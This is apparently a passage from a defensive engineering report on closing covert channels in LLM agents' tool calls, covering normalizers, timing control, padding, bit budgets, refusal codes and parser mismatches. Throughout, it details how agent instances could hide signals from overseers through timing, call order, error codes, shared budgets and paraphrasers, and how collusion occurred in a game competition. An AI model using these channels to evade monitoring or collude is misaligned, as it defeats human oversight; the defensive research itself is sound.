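Code that the user wants to keep can't fit into templates, but a formatter can standardize its spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. It doesn't change variable names, comments, the order of functions or the choice of method. Some formatters also preserve small layout choices. Black, a formatter for Python, normally keeps a list spread over several lines if the author put a comma after the last item. A harness could also delete comments and rename variables in a fixed sequence. That may be acceptable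 for a script that runs once, but it would make code that people have to maintain much harder to read.

For prose, the first step is to remove characters that readers can't see or can't tell apart. The filter in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* strips invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic о in an English word, with their Latin equivalents. In the paper's tests, this reduced those channels to zero. However, Persian and several Indian languages need some of the invisible characters, which the filter treats as having no legitimate use, and replacing Cyrillic letters everywhere would damage Russian text. The rules should therefore depend on the language of the field. For an English note, allowing only printable ASCII characters keeps out both kinds of character, but it also rejects names such as Zoë.

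The filter can also rewrite wording by fixed rules, replacing synonyms with one standard word and putting contractions and active or passive sentences into one form. In a separate test of these rules, with 40 trials for each kind of choice, a receiver recovered 51.6 percent of the hidden bits, about what guessing would give. The test covered only the choices the rules were written to remove. An agent still decides which facts to mention and in what order. Replacing near-synonyms can also change the meaning in ways that matter in a contract or a medical note. A language model could rephrase the whole text, but that has its own risks, which a later section covers.

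Installing such a filter may not be enough, because by default it only logs its findings on repeated spaces, punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks of data, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. In the tests, it detected these channels every time but did not reduce their capacity until the testers switched on full enforcement.

| Method | What it preserves | What the agent can still choose |
|---|---|---|
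| Typed arguments | The actions that the designer foresaw | Any listed values that would serve equally well |
| Templates | Routine messages | The template and the words in its gaps |
| Code formatter | What the program does, with its names and comments | Names, comments, order and method |
| Rewriting by fixed rules | The approximate meaning | Facts, their order and any wording without a rule |

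### The new count for save_report

Two changes remain for `save_report`. Letting the harness assign the filename removes 41.4 bits. The designer can also replace the note's free text, which the earlier totals left out, with a choice of null or one of three fixed notes, such as "for review", "for approval" and "for the archive". Users who want to write their own notes can do so in the document store.

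| Version of the call | Filename | Note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical form, free filename and note | 41.4 bits | 1,314 bits | About 1,355 bits |
| Harness assigns the filename | 0 | 1,314 bits | 1,314 bits |
| Agent also picks the note from four values | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The call for the same report is now:

`{"folder":"finance","format":"pdf","note":null,"priority":3,"tags":["draft","europe","q3","sales"]}`

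The 2 bits cover only the call. If the agent wrote the report, its wording could carry far more to anyone who can open the file. For a routine sales report, the harness could fill a fixed template with figures from the database, so that the agent writes only the parts that need judgement.

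## Timing, size, order and number of calls

The final version of `save_report` leaves the model 2 bits of slack in the text of each call. But calls with the same text can arrive at different times, and an agent that makes several calls can vary their order and number. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), an eavesdropper can observe the timing, size, direction and frequency of traffic even when the connection is encrypted.

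A pattern of requests can reveal a lot even when the agent isn't trying to communicate. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes web pages whose owner can infer an agent's current subtask from which requests it makes, how many, in what order and when. An instance sending a hidden signal could vary the same things on purpose.

### Delaying and pacing calls

The simplest defence against timing signals is for the harness to delay each call by a random amount. This obscures differences that are small compared with the delay, but a random delay of two seconds can't hide a gap of several minutes. A receiver can also average out the random delays over many calls. Wu and Ford note in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) that early proposals to add random noise offered no formal limit on how much information could leak.

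The harness can also round the sending time by holding each call until the next point on a time grid, such as the next multiple of ten seconds. The receiver can still see which grid point the agent used, and even a small difference in timing sometimes changes it. For example, a call that is ready at nine seconds past the minute leaves at ten seconds past, but if it is ready two seconds later, it leaves at twenty seconds past.

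Fixed-rate release is stricter. The harness queues calls and releases one at each tick of a clock, so the gaps between calls are equal as long as the queue never runs empty. Users of an interactive agent would notice the delay this adds.

In May 2026, Alfredo Metere compared rounding and fixed-rate release in tests of the egress filter from *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. A sender hid random bits in the gaps between messages, and a receiver that knew the code tried to read them. Rounding left about one-fifth of the channel's capacity. With fixed-rate release, the receiver did no better than chance and the measured capacity fell to zero.

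That result covers one way of encoding bits and assumes a sender fast enough to keep messages waiting. The filter keeps messages at least one interval apart, but a sender can still create a longer gap by pausing. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (Ford, 2012) gives a limit that also holds when the sender pauses. At each tick, a paced queue reveals at most 1 bit of timing information, which is whether the queue was empty. Ford's argument is informal, but the count is easy to check.

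Suppose a receiver can see whether each time slot contains a `save_report` call. With 60 slots a minute, the calls can form 2⁶⁰ patterns and so carry up to 60 bits a minute. With one slot a minute, they can carry at most 1 bit a minute.

| Slots per minute | Maximum capacity | Longest wait with an empty queue | Calls needed to fill every slot for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 bits per minute | 1 second | 86,400 |
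| 6 | 6 bits per minute | 10 seconds | 8,640 |
| 1 | 1 bit per minute | 1 minute | 1,440 |

An agent that makes few calls can't reach the maximum, but it can still send a lot of information. If it makes exactly one call a minute and can choose any of the sixty slots, its choice can carry 5.9 bits. Releasing calls less often removes most of this capacity but causes long waits when many calls are ready at once. With one slot a minute, the last of ten calls could wait ten minutes.

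### Filler calls

The agent can choose whether to make a call in each slot, so each slot can carry 1 bit, however slow the clock is. The harness can remove this presence bit by sending a filler call whenever a slot would otherwise be empty.

Filling empty slots with filler calls works only if the receiver can't tell them from real ones. If the receiver sees only encrypted traffic, the harness can send filler messages of the usual size, which the server recognizes and discards. With one slot a minute and ten real reports a day, 1,430 of the 1,440 daily calls would be filler.

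A receiver who can list the finance folder could still see the pattern, because discarded filler calls leave no files. To hide the pattern from that receiver, the harness would have to save 1,430 meaningless reports a day, and the finance team would struggle to find the real ones. Filler is even less suitable for a tool that sends emails or pays invoices. Because filler is intrusive, Metere's filter leaves it off by default.

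Read-only calls, such as searches, change nothing, but they still reveal their contents to the service that receives them. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save time by sending calls they will probably need, before they decide whether to use the results. Limiting these early calls to read-only tools did not reduce what outside services could infer about the user's intent. Only policies that changed or stopped the calls before they were sent reduced it, because nobody can take back a call once a service has received it. The harness should therefore write the filler itself, with fixed content unrelated to the agent's task. It should also turn off early calls where it can, since they give the agent more calls to vary.

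Where filler calls would do harm, the harness can instead check the number of calls against the user's request. If the user asked for one saved report by noon, the harness can release the save call at noon, or alert the user if the agent hasn't made one. The agent can still withhold the call, but the user will then see that it failed at the task.

### Predictive mitigation

A fixed clock wastes time when some jobs take a second and others take minutes. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposed a component that delays a system's outputs to limit how much information their timing carries. The designer can choose any limit, but a lower one makes the system slower.

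Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to systems that answer requests. For an agent, the user's request could be the input and the resulting tool call the output:

1. The mitigator predicts how long the output will take, using only public information such as the type of request.
2. It adds this time to the moment when the request arrived or the system became free, whichever was later.
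3. If the output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time.
4. If the output is late, the mitigator doubles its prediction for later requests, in the simplest version from 1 to 2 to 4 time units and so on.

A period in which every prediction holds is called an epoch. Within an epoch the schedule fixes all the times, so a receiver learns only how many outputs there were. With M requests, that number has at most M + 1 possible values, or log₂(M + 1) bits. If no job can take longer than T time units, doubling allows at most about log₂(T + 1) + 1 epochs before the prediction is long enough for every job. For a single type of request, the timing can therefore leak at most

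log₂(M + 1) × (log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits.

Suppose the first prediction is one second and no job takes longer than 300 seconds. A thousand requests can then leak at most 92 bits, an average of less than a tenth of a bit per request. A hundred thousand requests can leak only 153 bits at most, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of requests.

Using several request types makes the predictions more accurate but raises the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a web page that needed 49 requests to load. Compared with no mitigation, loading took about 30 percent longer with seven types and almost three times as long with two. The limit was below 850 bits for 100,000 requests with seven types, and lower with two.

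The formula assumes one output for each input. An agent that can make any number of calls per request violates this assumption, so the harness also has to fix or cap the number of calls. An agent could also miss its predicted times on purpose. Each miss would slow down later calls, and Wu and Ford warn that repeated doubling may make the delays grow without limit.

Wei, Harris and colleagues challenged the method's use for general-purpose programs. They found that some secret inputs still have the worst leakage after mitigation, and that these inputs are hard to predict. A low limit on the total leak may therefore give little protection to a particular secret.

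### Batches and the order of calls

With batching, the harness collects the calls that become ready during a fixed window and sends them together when the window ends. A burst of ten calls can then leave in one window instead of taking up ten slots. *AgenticOS* proposes this for agents' external requests, but it presents only a design, without measurements.

Wu and Ford built batching into Deterland, a system for running virtual machines in a data centre. The only timing information an outside observer can get in each interval is whether the batch was ready on time, which is at most 1 bit. This limit depends on running each program for a fixed number of instructions per interval and keeping it from reading a real clock, so that delays on the machine can't change what goes into a batch.

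An ordinary agent isn't confined in this way, and the limit never covered signals that a program puts in the batch itself. The information that the number of calls can carry therefore needs a separate estimate. A batch of zero to ten identical calls has eleven possible sizes, so its size can carry up to about 3.5 bits.

Batching also slows down sequential work. In Deterland, a request and its response together take two to three extra intervals. With one-second intervals, this adds 40 to 60 seconds when an agent makes twenty calls in a row, each based on the last result, but only two or three seconds when it sends twenty independent calls in a single batch.

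The order of calls within a batch can also carry a signal. Five different calls have 120 possible orders, enough to encode about 6.9 bits. If no call affects the result of another, the harness can sort them alphabetically by tool name and canonical arguments, which leaves only one possible order.

When some calls depend on others, the harness can't sort them freely. For example, an agent has to create a folder before saving a report in it. If a batch of five calls contains one such pair, 60 orders still work, and the choice among them can carry 5.9 bits. The harness can reduce the 60 orders to one by always sending the alphabetically first call whose prerequisites have finished. The rules about prerequisites should come from the people who run the tools, because an agent that could declare its own prerequisites could use them to choose the order.

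Some dependencies between calls are less obvious. Saving a report and archiving its folder may succeed in either order, but the report ends up in a different place depending on which happens first. If nobody can confirm that two calls are independent, the harness should keep the agent's order, and the reviewer should record how many bits the choice of order could carry.

The harness can sort only calls that the agent submits together. If the agent makes five searches one at a time, it still chooses their order. A search tool that accepts a list of queries would let the harness sort them, but an agent sometimes needs one answer before it can write the next query.

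The harness also needs a rule for when to return results. *ChronosAttack* (2026) describes attacks that change only the timing of tool results. Delays and reordering can therefore affect an agent's work even if it eventually reads every result. Returning each batch of results in one fixed order at least makes this effect consistent. Tools whose results quickly go out of date, such as share-price lookups, may need shorter windows.

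### Padding to a fixed size

A receiver who can't decrypt a call can often still see its length. The arguments of the `save_report` call from the previous section are 99 bytes long with a null note, 107 with "for review", 109 with "for approval" and 112 with "for the archive". Because each choice has a different length, the receiver can still get the full 2 bits.

The longest arguments that the final format allows are 116 bytes long. If the harness pads the arguments to 128 bytes before encryption and the rest of the message has a fixed length, all calls look the same size. This padding adds 16 to 29 bytes to each of the four calls above.

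Padding uses more bandwidth when messages vary widely in size. If the harness rounds every message up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 kilobytes, the choice of size can still carry 2 bits. Padding every message to 64 kilobytes would prevent this, but a one-kilobyte message would then use 64 times as much bandwidth.

The agent must not control the padding. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that hid messages in the padding bytes of network packets. *AgenticOS* would fill the unused space with random bytes, which is safe only if the agent can't choose them. If the padding is encrypted, zeros are simpler and leave the agent nothing to choose.

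Padding of random length gives weaker protection. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested it on the encrypted answers that language models send to users a few words at a time, using eavesdropping software designed to identify conversations that began with certain questions. For GPT-4o-mini, random padding cut the software's score (area under the precision-recall curve) from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. In separate tests on the same model, sending five tokens at a time cut it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and adding fake packets cut it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent.

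Batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test, but GPT-4o-mini was harder to protect. All of these models were leaking information by accident. A cooperating sender could choose patterns that survive the noise, so the same defences would probably be less effective against it.

A defence against one kind of signal can leave the others open. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) treats padding as a change to size alone and delay as a change to timing alone, while dummy packets can alter both. Batching hides the length of each message but not the total length of the group, as *NetEcho* (2025) points out for tokens. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) concludes that a defence has to shape the whole traffic profile, because attackers can combine the signals. For tool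 calls, this means sending batches at fixed times, each with a fixed number of calls of a fixed size.

### Caps and the bit budget

Where a fixed number of calls isn't practical, a cap limits how much information an agent can hide in the number. Suppose an agent can save up to fifteen unnecessary reports. Anyone who can see the document store's sequence numbers can work out how many it saved, and the sixteen possible counts can encode 4 bits. The harness can instead allow only one save per request and handle any retries itself, though a user who wants a corrected version would then have to make a new request.

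A bit budget limits the total number of hidden bits from all these sources. In the egress filter, each destination has an allowance that refills at a set rate. The filter estimates how many bits each message could hide and subtracts that number from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the filter delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

The filter bases its estimates on signs such as encoded blocks of data, which it counts at up to 6 bits per character. It overestimates on purpose, so harmless attachments can use up the budget. It can also miss a signal in an ordinary-looking choice, such as which of four notes to attach. For tool calls, the harness can instead count the full slack from the audit against the budget.

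Suppose `save_report` has an allowance of 60 bits a day and one slot an hour. Each slot can be empty or contain a call with one of the four note values. These five possibilities can carry about 2.3 bits per slot, so a day's 24 slots use about 56 bits. The harness has to count empty slots against the allowance too, because an empty slot also carries information. If the agent could write a free-text note of 200 characters, a single call would use about 22 days' allowance.

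Unused allowance needs a limit, or an agent could save it for months and send a long message all at once. If the harness stores at most 60 bits and adds 60 a day, the agent can send at most 60 stored bits plus 420 from refills in a week, or 480 in total.

If one receiver can read several destinations, their separate budgets add up. Ten destinations with 60 bits a day each would give that receiver 600 bits a day, so the harness needs an overall limit too. It should stop agents from creating new destinations, since each would come with its own budget.

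## Keeping the normalizer from becoming a channel

The canonical formats in the earlier sections rely on a normalizer, the component that converts each incoming call to canonical form or rejects it. It handles every agent's calls, and other programs can read its outputs and error messages and sometimes measure its delays. A badly designed normalizer could therefore pass signals on or create new ones.

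### What a fixed rule can't add

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what a simple normalizer can leak. Let S be a secret that the sending instance holds, C its call and N the normalizer's output. I(S; C) is the number of bits that the call reveals about the secret. If a fixed rule computes N from C and uses nothing else, then

I(S; N) ≤ I(S; C, N) = I(S; C).

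The first step holds because a reader who has both the call and the output knows at least as much as one who has only the output. The second holds because anyone with the call can use the rule to work out the output, so the output adds no information.

The inequality alone doesn't make the output safe, since a normalizer that copied every call unchanged would also satisfy it. The normalizer limits hidden signals by merging different texts into one. An agent could write the original `save_report` request in at least 112,320 ways, even with the filename fixed. In the final format, only four outputs fit that request, one for each value of the note, so the output can carry at most 2 hidden bits, no matter what the original text contained.

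That limit holds only if the output depends solely on the call and the reader can't see anything else. A real normalizer may return error messages, take longer on some calls, store information from earlier ones, or use a synonym list that changes. The original text may also remain in a log.

Random numbers are a less obvious risk. If they are independent of the secret and the call, the inequality still holds. But a sender that can predict them can pick a call to get the output it wants, and one that can't predict them may be able to repeat a call until a useful output comes up. Nor can a reviewer tell afterwards whether the numbers were really random. The normalizer should therefore not use private random numbers. (The next section uses public ones, which anyone can check.)

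### Refusals and retries

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes a protocol in which a message takes effect only if a verifier accepts it. The verifier makes six checks in a fixed order, including whether the message follows the current policy and is in canonical form. If a check fails, the verifier rejects the message and returns that check's code, so there are seven possible outcomes, including acceptance. If an agent can cause each failure on purpose, it can send log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits per attempt to anyone who sees the codes.

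Retries increase this quickly. If the agent may retry up to three times, it can succeed after zero, one, two or three refusals, or fail all four times. Each refusal can have any of the six codes, so there are 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 possible histories, which can carry 10.6 bits. That is five times the slack in the `save_report` call.

| Refusal codes that others can see | Retries allowed | Possible histories | Maximum capacity |
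|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1,555 | 10.6 bits |
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 bit |

An error message can carry much more information than an error code. In the Model Context Protocol, an error contains an integer code, a text message and an optional data field of any type. The sample message for one kind of error quotes two values from the faulty request. If a server does the same, any text that an agent puts in those values also reaches the error log. A fixed message such as "Invalid request" avoids this.

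An agent that receives only "Invalid request" may not know what to correct. The harness can give the detailed reason to the instance that made the call, since that instance already knows what it wrote. Shared logs should contain only the accepted call or a single refusal code. If another instance takes over the conversation, the harness should first remove the failed attempts. Engineers who need the details can use a separate log that agents can't read.

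Refusals can also reveal information to the sender. The filter in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* blocks credentials and values marked as sensitive. If a filter compares messages with a list of real passwords, an agent can guess a password and learn from the refusal that the guess was right. The normalizer should therefore hold no secrets. A separate component can check for sensitive values, give no reason for its refusals and stop the agent after a few attempts.

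### Processing time

If a normalizer stops at the first failed check, it responds sooner when an early check fails than when a late one does, so the delay can reveal the reason for a refusal even if the message doesn't. Long or deeply nested calls also take more time to process.

The normalizer can reject oversized calls before parsing them and send every answer a fixed time after the call arrives. Canonicalization usually took less than 2 milliseconds in the *Faramesh* tests, so a wait of 10 milliseconds would probably cover nearly all calls. The normalizer would refuse any call that took longer. If the harness already releases calls in fixed time slots, the next slot can serve as the deadline.

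### Memory and shared budgets

A normalizer with memory can pass information between agents that never exchange messages. Suppose it recognizes repeated requests, and two agents try to save the same report. If the second agent is told "already saved", it learns that the first made the call. The harness can prevent this by looking for repeats only among calls from the same instance.

Shared bit budgets have the same problem. Suppose two agents share an allowance of 60 bits for one destination, and each call uses 2 bits. One agent can make anywhere from 0 to 30 calls, and the other can work out that number by counting how many calls it can still make before the harness stops it. With 31 possible counts, the first agent can send the second almost 5 bits.

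The harness can instead divide the allowance in advance. With four agents, each would get 15 bits, and none could see or affect another's share. But a busy agent couldn't use an idle agent's unused bits.

### Changing rules

Anyone who can edit the normalizer's list of aliases can use it to signal to anyone who can test it. For example, if somebody removes "accounts" as an alias for "finance", a call that used the alias successfully on Monday fails on Tuesday. This is especially risky if the software learns new aliases from agents' calls, because an agent can then change the list through its own calls.

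Only the people who run the tool should change the list, and they should do so in numbered releases. The harness can record a hash of the version it used for each call. In Tailor's protocol, the verifier checks a hash of the policy with every message, so it would detect an unannounced change.

*Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* gives the opposite advice. It proposes a network normalizer that regularly picks a new random set of rules to apply. Two cooperating parties can test a fixed normalizer to learn which hiding methods it misses, and changing the rules makes this harder. In the experiments, hidden messages took longer to get through, while processor load stayed about the same.

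Switching off some rules makes sense for a network device that lacks the capacity to apply every rule to every packet. Agents make far fewer calls, so a tool-call normalizer can apply all its rules every time, and switching some off would only create gaps.

### Copies of the original text

A normalizer can't remove a signal from copies that other software made before the normalizer ran. The model's original text may remain in the conversation, the provider's records or a crash report. The harness should replace the call in the conversation with its canonical form before another instance of the model reads it, and ordinary logging should happen after normalization.

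Deleting every original would also destroy evidence, because only the originals show whether an agent has been trying to send signals through the order of its arguments. The harness can encrypt the originals, keep them for a limited time, and give access only to the people who investigate such cases.

### Refusing or rewriting

If an agent lists a report's tags in the wrong order, the normalizer can refuse the call or sort the tags. Sorting is quicker because the model doesn't have to write the call again. It also gives every order the same result, while a visible refusal lets the agent signal by choosing whether to make the mistake.

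A wrong rewrite can change what the agent asked for. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) discuss this risk for network traffic in *Network Intrusion Detection*. If two copies of a packet fragment contain different data, a normalizer can safely drop either one because the traffic was already faulty. Other traffic is valid but ambiguous. For example, a packet with a low limit on how many machines may forward it might never reach its destination, so a monitor can't tell whether the receiver will see it. Raising the limit solves this but breaks `traceroute`, a diagnostic tool that relies on low limits. Handley and his coauthors leave such decisions to each site, but warn that people often undervalue preserving the original meaning.

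For tool calls, the normalizer should remove a difference only if the people who run the tool have confirmed that it has no effect. In `save_report`, such differences include key order, white space, number formatting and tag order. The normalizer should reject a call that has two possible readings or contains an undeclared field. If an agent adds `"replace_old": true` and the normalizer drops the field, the tool will save a new report when the agent meant to replace an old one.

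The server can be stricter than the harness. Calls that come through the harness are already canonical, so a call in any other form points to a bug or a client that has bypassed the harness. The server should reject it and alert someone. This also enforces Brömme's condition that each action has exactly one accepted encoding.

Rewriting should leave no mark that other agents can see. If the result included a notice such as "arguments reordered", the agent could again send 1 hidden bit by choosing whether to trigger the notice. The harness can instead count each agent's rewrites and show the totals only to people. A sudden rise would be a reason to look at the original texts.

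### When two programs read a call differently

In a parser mismatch, two programs read the same bytes as different actions. Suppose a call contains

`"folder": "finance", "folder": "legal"`

If a call gives two values for the folder, the checking program may keep the first and approve saving the report in the finance folder, while the tool may keep the last and save it in the legal folder. Both programs work as intended, but the tool's action is not the one that was approved.

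The Model Context Protocol's official library for the Go programming language had two flaws of this kind in early 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions before 1.3.1 accepted `Method` or `METHOD` in place of `method` because Go's standard JSON parser ignores capitalization when matching keys. The protocol defines exact names, so a filter that looked only for those could miss a field that the library then used.

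The developers switched to a case-sensitive parser, but OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the new parser ignored null characters at the end of a key. If a message contained the key both with and without trailing null characters, the parser used whichever came last, so that one could override what a filter had inspected. Version 1.4.1 fixed this. The official Python and TypeScript libraries would have rejected the same messages, so comparing the libraries could have exposed the flaw.

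Repeating a value in two places also creates a risk of mismatch. A gateway may route a request by its Model Context Protocol (MCP) headers, while the server acts on the body. The MCP proposal that introduced these headers describes how a dishonest client could use a mismatch to send a request to a less secure region, avoid a usage limit by giving another customer's identifier, or disguise the operation to get past a security policy.

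Any server that reads the body must therefore compare the two and, if they differ, reject the request with HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error (code -32020). The Model Context Protocol's sample message for this error quotes both values, so it is one of the messages that should use fixed text. If the mismatch involves a copied argument, the client should also fetch the tool list again and retry, which adds requests that others can see.

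The server's check may come too late for the gateway, which has already routed the request and perhaps logged it. Older versions of the Model Context Protocol don't require the check, so the protocol advises gateways that apply policies based on these headers to reject requests that use an older version or don't give one. Even matching headers don't prove that a request is allowed, because the agent may have chosen both values, so the server still has to check the user's permissions.

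### Rebuilding the call

The safest way to avoid a mismatch is for the normalizer to parse the call, read the declared fields, discard the original text and write a new call from the values. This keeps duplicate keys and odd spellings from reaching the tool. The harness should write the headers from the same values, so they always match the body.

Checking a call and then forwarding the original is weaker than forwarding a normalized version, because the tool has to interpret the original text again. In an example from Handley and his coauthors, a sender transmits two versions of each of four letters: n or r, i or o, c or o, and e or t. Depending on which versions the receiver keeps, it may read "nice", "root" or any of fourteen other combinations. A monitor could try to follow every reading, but each further pair would double the number. Their normalizer passes on only one version of each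 letter, so the monitor and the receiver both see "noct".

No other program should change the call after the normalizer has rebuilt it. Tailor treats any later change that the verifier doesn't check again as a serious design defect, even if measured leakage is low. Steps that may look harmless, such as translating a message, adjusting its formatting or removing private details, should come before normalization, or the call should go through the normalizer again.

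### Language models as rewriters

Fixed rules can't rephrase arbitrary prose, so a designer might use a language model instead. The egress filter has an optional component that gives each message to a model with a fixed prompt and sends the model's version in place of the original. This can remove habits of wording and sentence order that no list of rules covers.

It also gives up most of the properties that make a normalizer easy to check. The model may produce different text each time, and instructions hidden in the message may influence it. The fixed prompt tells the model to treat the message only as data, but Metere acknowledges that this may not stop a determined attack. If the model is unavailable, the filter sends the original text. Metere left this component out of the benchmark because its output isn't reproducible, so nobody has measured how much hidden information it removes.

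A rewriting model also has many acceptable ways to phrase each message. If it can see the agent's conversation or other private data, its wording could reveal information that the original message didn't contain. If it is a copy of the agent's model, it may recognize the agent's hidden signals and preserve them.

Tailor's tests suggest that restricting the format works better than rephrasing. The tests scored a decoder on how much more often it correctly recovered hidden information from agents' messages than it would have by always giving the most likely answer. The agents used small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

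| Treatment of the messages | Decoder's advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 points | 62.5 percent |
| Paraphrasing | 24.1 points | 59.7 percent |
| Sanitizing | 18.1 points | 74.8 percent |
| Strict schema only | 0 points | 83.3 percent |

Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the decoder's advantage. A strict schema removed all of it and also helped the agents complete more tasks. The schema result applies only to the signals and decoders in this test, and a better decoder might still find a hidden signal.

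If only a model can interpret the text, the harness can have the model choose from a fixed list instead of writing freely. For example, the model could read an agent's free-text note and pick one of the four accepted values. Its output could then carry at most 2 bits, even if the model were working with the agent. The model might pick the wrong value, so the user should be able to correct it.

### Related designs from computer security

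The US Naval Research Laboratory dealt with a similar problem when it built the Pump, a device that moves messages from a less secret network, Low, to a more secret one, High. Low needs acknowledgements to confirm that its messages have arrived, but these travel in the forbidden direction. Someone on the High side could send information to Low by choosing when to acknowledge each message.

*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump in Mitigating Covert Timing Channels* explains that the Pump stores messages in a buffer between the two networks, Low and High, and adds random variation to the timing of the acknowledgements. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) says the aim was to reduce the covert channel without making the system slower or less reliable. The Pump can't remove the channel completely, because it has to slow Low down when High falls behind and the buffer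 fills up. Kang, Moskowitz and Lee (1996) also had to weigh fairness and protection against denial-of-service attacks in *A network pump*, an earlier paper on a version for larger networks.

The harness could acknowledge a `save_report` call by replying "queued" at a fixed time, and report any later failure to the user. The agent would then learn nothing from how long the document store took. This doesn't work for a search, because the agent needs the result before it can continue.

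Cryptographic reverse firewalls, which Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed in 2015, protect people whose encryption software may be leaking their secrets. Encrypted messages have to look random, so they can't have a single canonical form. The firewall instead mixes fresh randomness into each outgoing message, which destroys any signal in the sender's choice of random numbers. It doesn't need the user's keys. Tool calls rarely need such a firewall because the harness can do the encryption itself.

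Access control encryption, which Ivan Damgård, Helene Haagh and Claudio Orlandi introduced in 2016, controls who can communicate with whom. Every encrypted message goes through a sanitizer that can't read it or tell who sent it. Only receivers the sender has permission to reach can decrypt the sanitized message, even if the sender and a forbidden receiver cooperate. The method could stop two agents from communicating, but it doesn't limit what a permitted sender can hide in a message to a permitted receiver.

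### A specification for the normalizer

A normalizer for the final version of `save_report` can be very short:

```
normalize(call):
    on any error or timeout: return REFUSED
    if call is longer than 1,000 bytes: return REFUSED
    action = parse(call)       # error if a key appears twice
    check_schema(action)       # error if a field is undeclared
    sort action.tags
    return canonical_json(action)
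```

It should have five properties, which a reviewer can test separately:

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | The result depends only on the call and a numbered version of the rules | Repeat a call at different times and after different earlier calls |
| Idempotent | A canonical call comes out unchanged | Feed each output back in |
| Closed on failure | Any error leads to a refusal | Cause crashes, timeouts and missing files |
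| No secrets | The program has no access to keys, conversations or private data | Inspect its permissions |
| Reproducible | A second implementation gives the same result | Compare the two on the same calls |

Budgets and fixed time slots need a memory or a clock, so they belong in a separate component that receives only canonical calls. The reviewer can then audit that component's leaks separately.

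Failing closed takes some care because many programs ignore errors in their add-ons so that a faulty add-on can't stop everything else. Such a program would let a message through if a security check tried to block it by raising an error. The egress filter avoids this by cancelling the message whenever a check crashes, provided the check is set to enforce its decisions. But an agent could then block other agents' calls by overloading the normalizer, and those agents could read the outage as a signal. Handley and his coauthors warn of similar denial-of-service attacks on network normalizers. Limiting each agent's processing time and memory separately reduces both risks.

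A pure normalizer can also restart safely because it has no stored state to lose. Handley et al. point out that a network normalizer may lose its record of open connections when it restarts, and that a patient attacker can keep a connection open until this happens. Keeping no state suits MCP, whose servers must already treat each request independently.

### Checking by replay

To check that a normalizer follows its rules, a reviewer can run recorded calls through a second implementation and compare the results. The second version should use a different parser, or both may make the same mistake. If the normalizer handles a fraction f of calls wrongly and the reviewer rechecks m calls at random, Tailor gives the probability of finding at least one fault as

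1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If 1 percent of calls have a fault, rechecking 300 calls has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At a fault rate of 0.1 percent, the chance drops to about 26 percent, and the reviewer needs to recheck about 3,000 calls to reach 95 percent. The reviewer should pick the calls after the normalizer has processed them, so that a dishonest normalizer can't process only the checked calls correctly.

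Random checks often miss rare faults. If one call in 10,000 is wrong, rechecking 300 finds a fault only 3 percent of the time, and a single wrong call may be enough to leak something important. Normalization is fast enough to recheck every call. At the median speed reported in *Faramesh*, a million calls would take about seven minutes.

Replaying calls later requires keeping their original texts, which carries the risks described above. The harness can instead run both implementations as each call arrives and refuse the call if they disagree. It then needs to keep the original texts of only the calls on which they disagree.

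Tailor's protocol can instead attach a cryptographic proof that a message follows the rules, which is useful when outsiders can't inspect the system. But each turn took a median of 27.5 seconds when every message had a proof. When only about one turn in six had a proof, the other turns took 0.3 milliseconds. For a program as small as the `save_report` normalizer, a second implementation adds much less overhead.

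## Choosing among actions that are all valid

The normalizer gives each `save_report` call a single spelling, but four different calls still fit the user's request, one for each value of the note. Making the format stricter does not remove this semantic slack.

*Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games* (Murdoch and Zieliński, 2004) describes a real case from a Cambridge University programming competition in which programs played a variant of Connect-4 against each other. Each program received only the number of its opponent's move, so there was only one way to write each move. But in many positions several moves were equally good, and the programs from Murdoch and Zieliński's group recognized each other by which of these they played. Some then lost on purpose, and the group's entries took the first six places in the league. After ten moves there were between 960 and 5,760 possible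 sequences, enough to carry 9.9 to 12.5 bits.

Accepting only the best action may not help much, because several actions can tie for best. In tic-tac-toe, for example, all nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly. Ritchey and Rego (2013), in *Covert Channels in Combinatorial Games*, estimated how much information the two players, X and O, could hide in their moves. When an observer treated only stupid moves as suspicious, X could hide about 7.5 bits per game and O about 6.7. When the observer treated every move short of the best as suspicious, O could hide only 4.3 bits, but X could still hide 7.5.

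### How much a choice can carry

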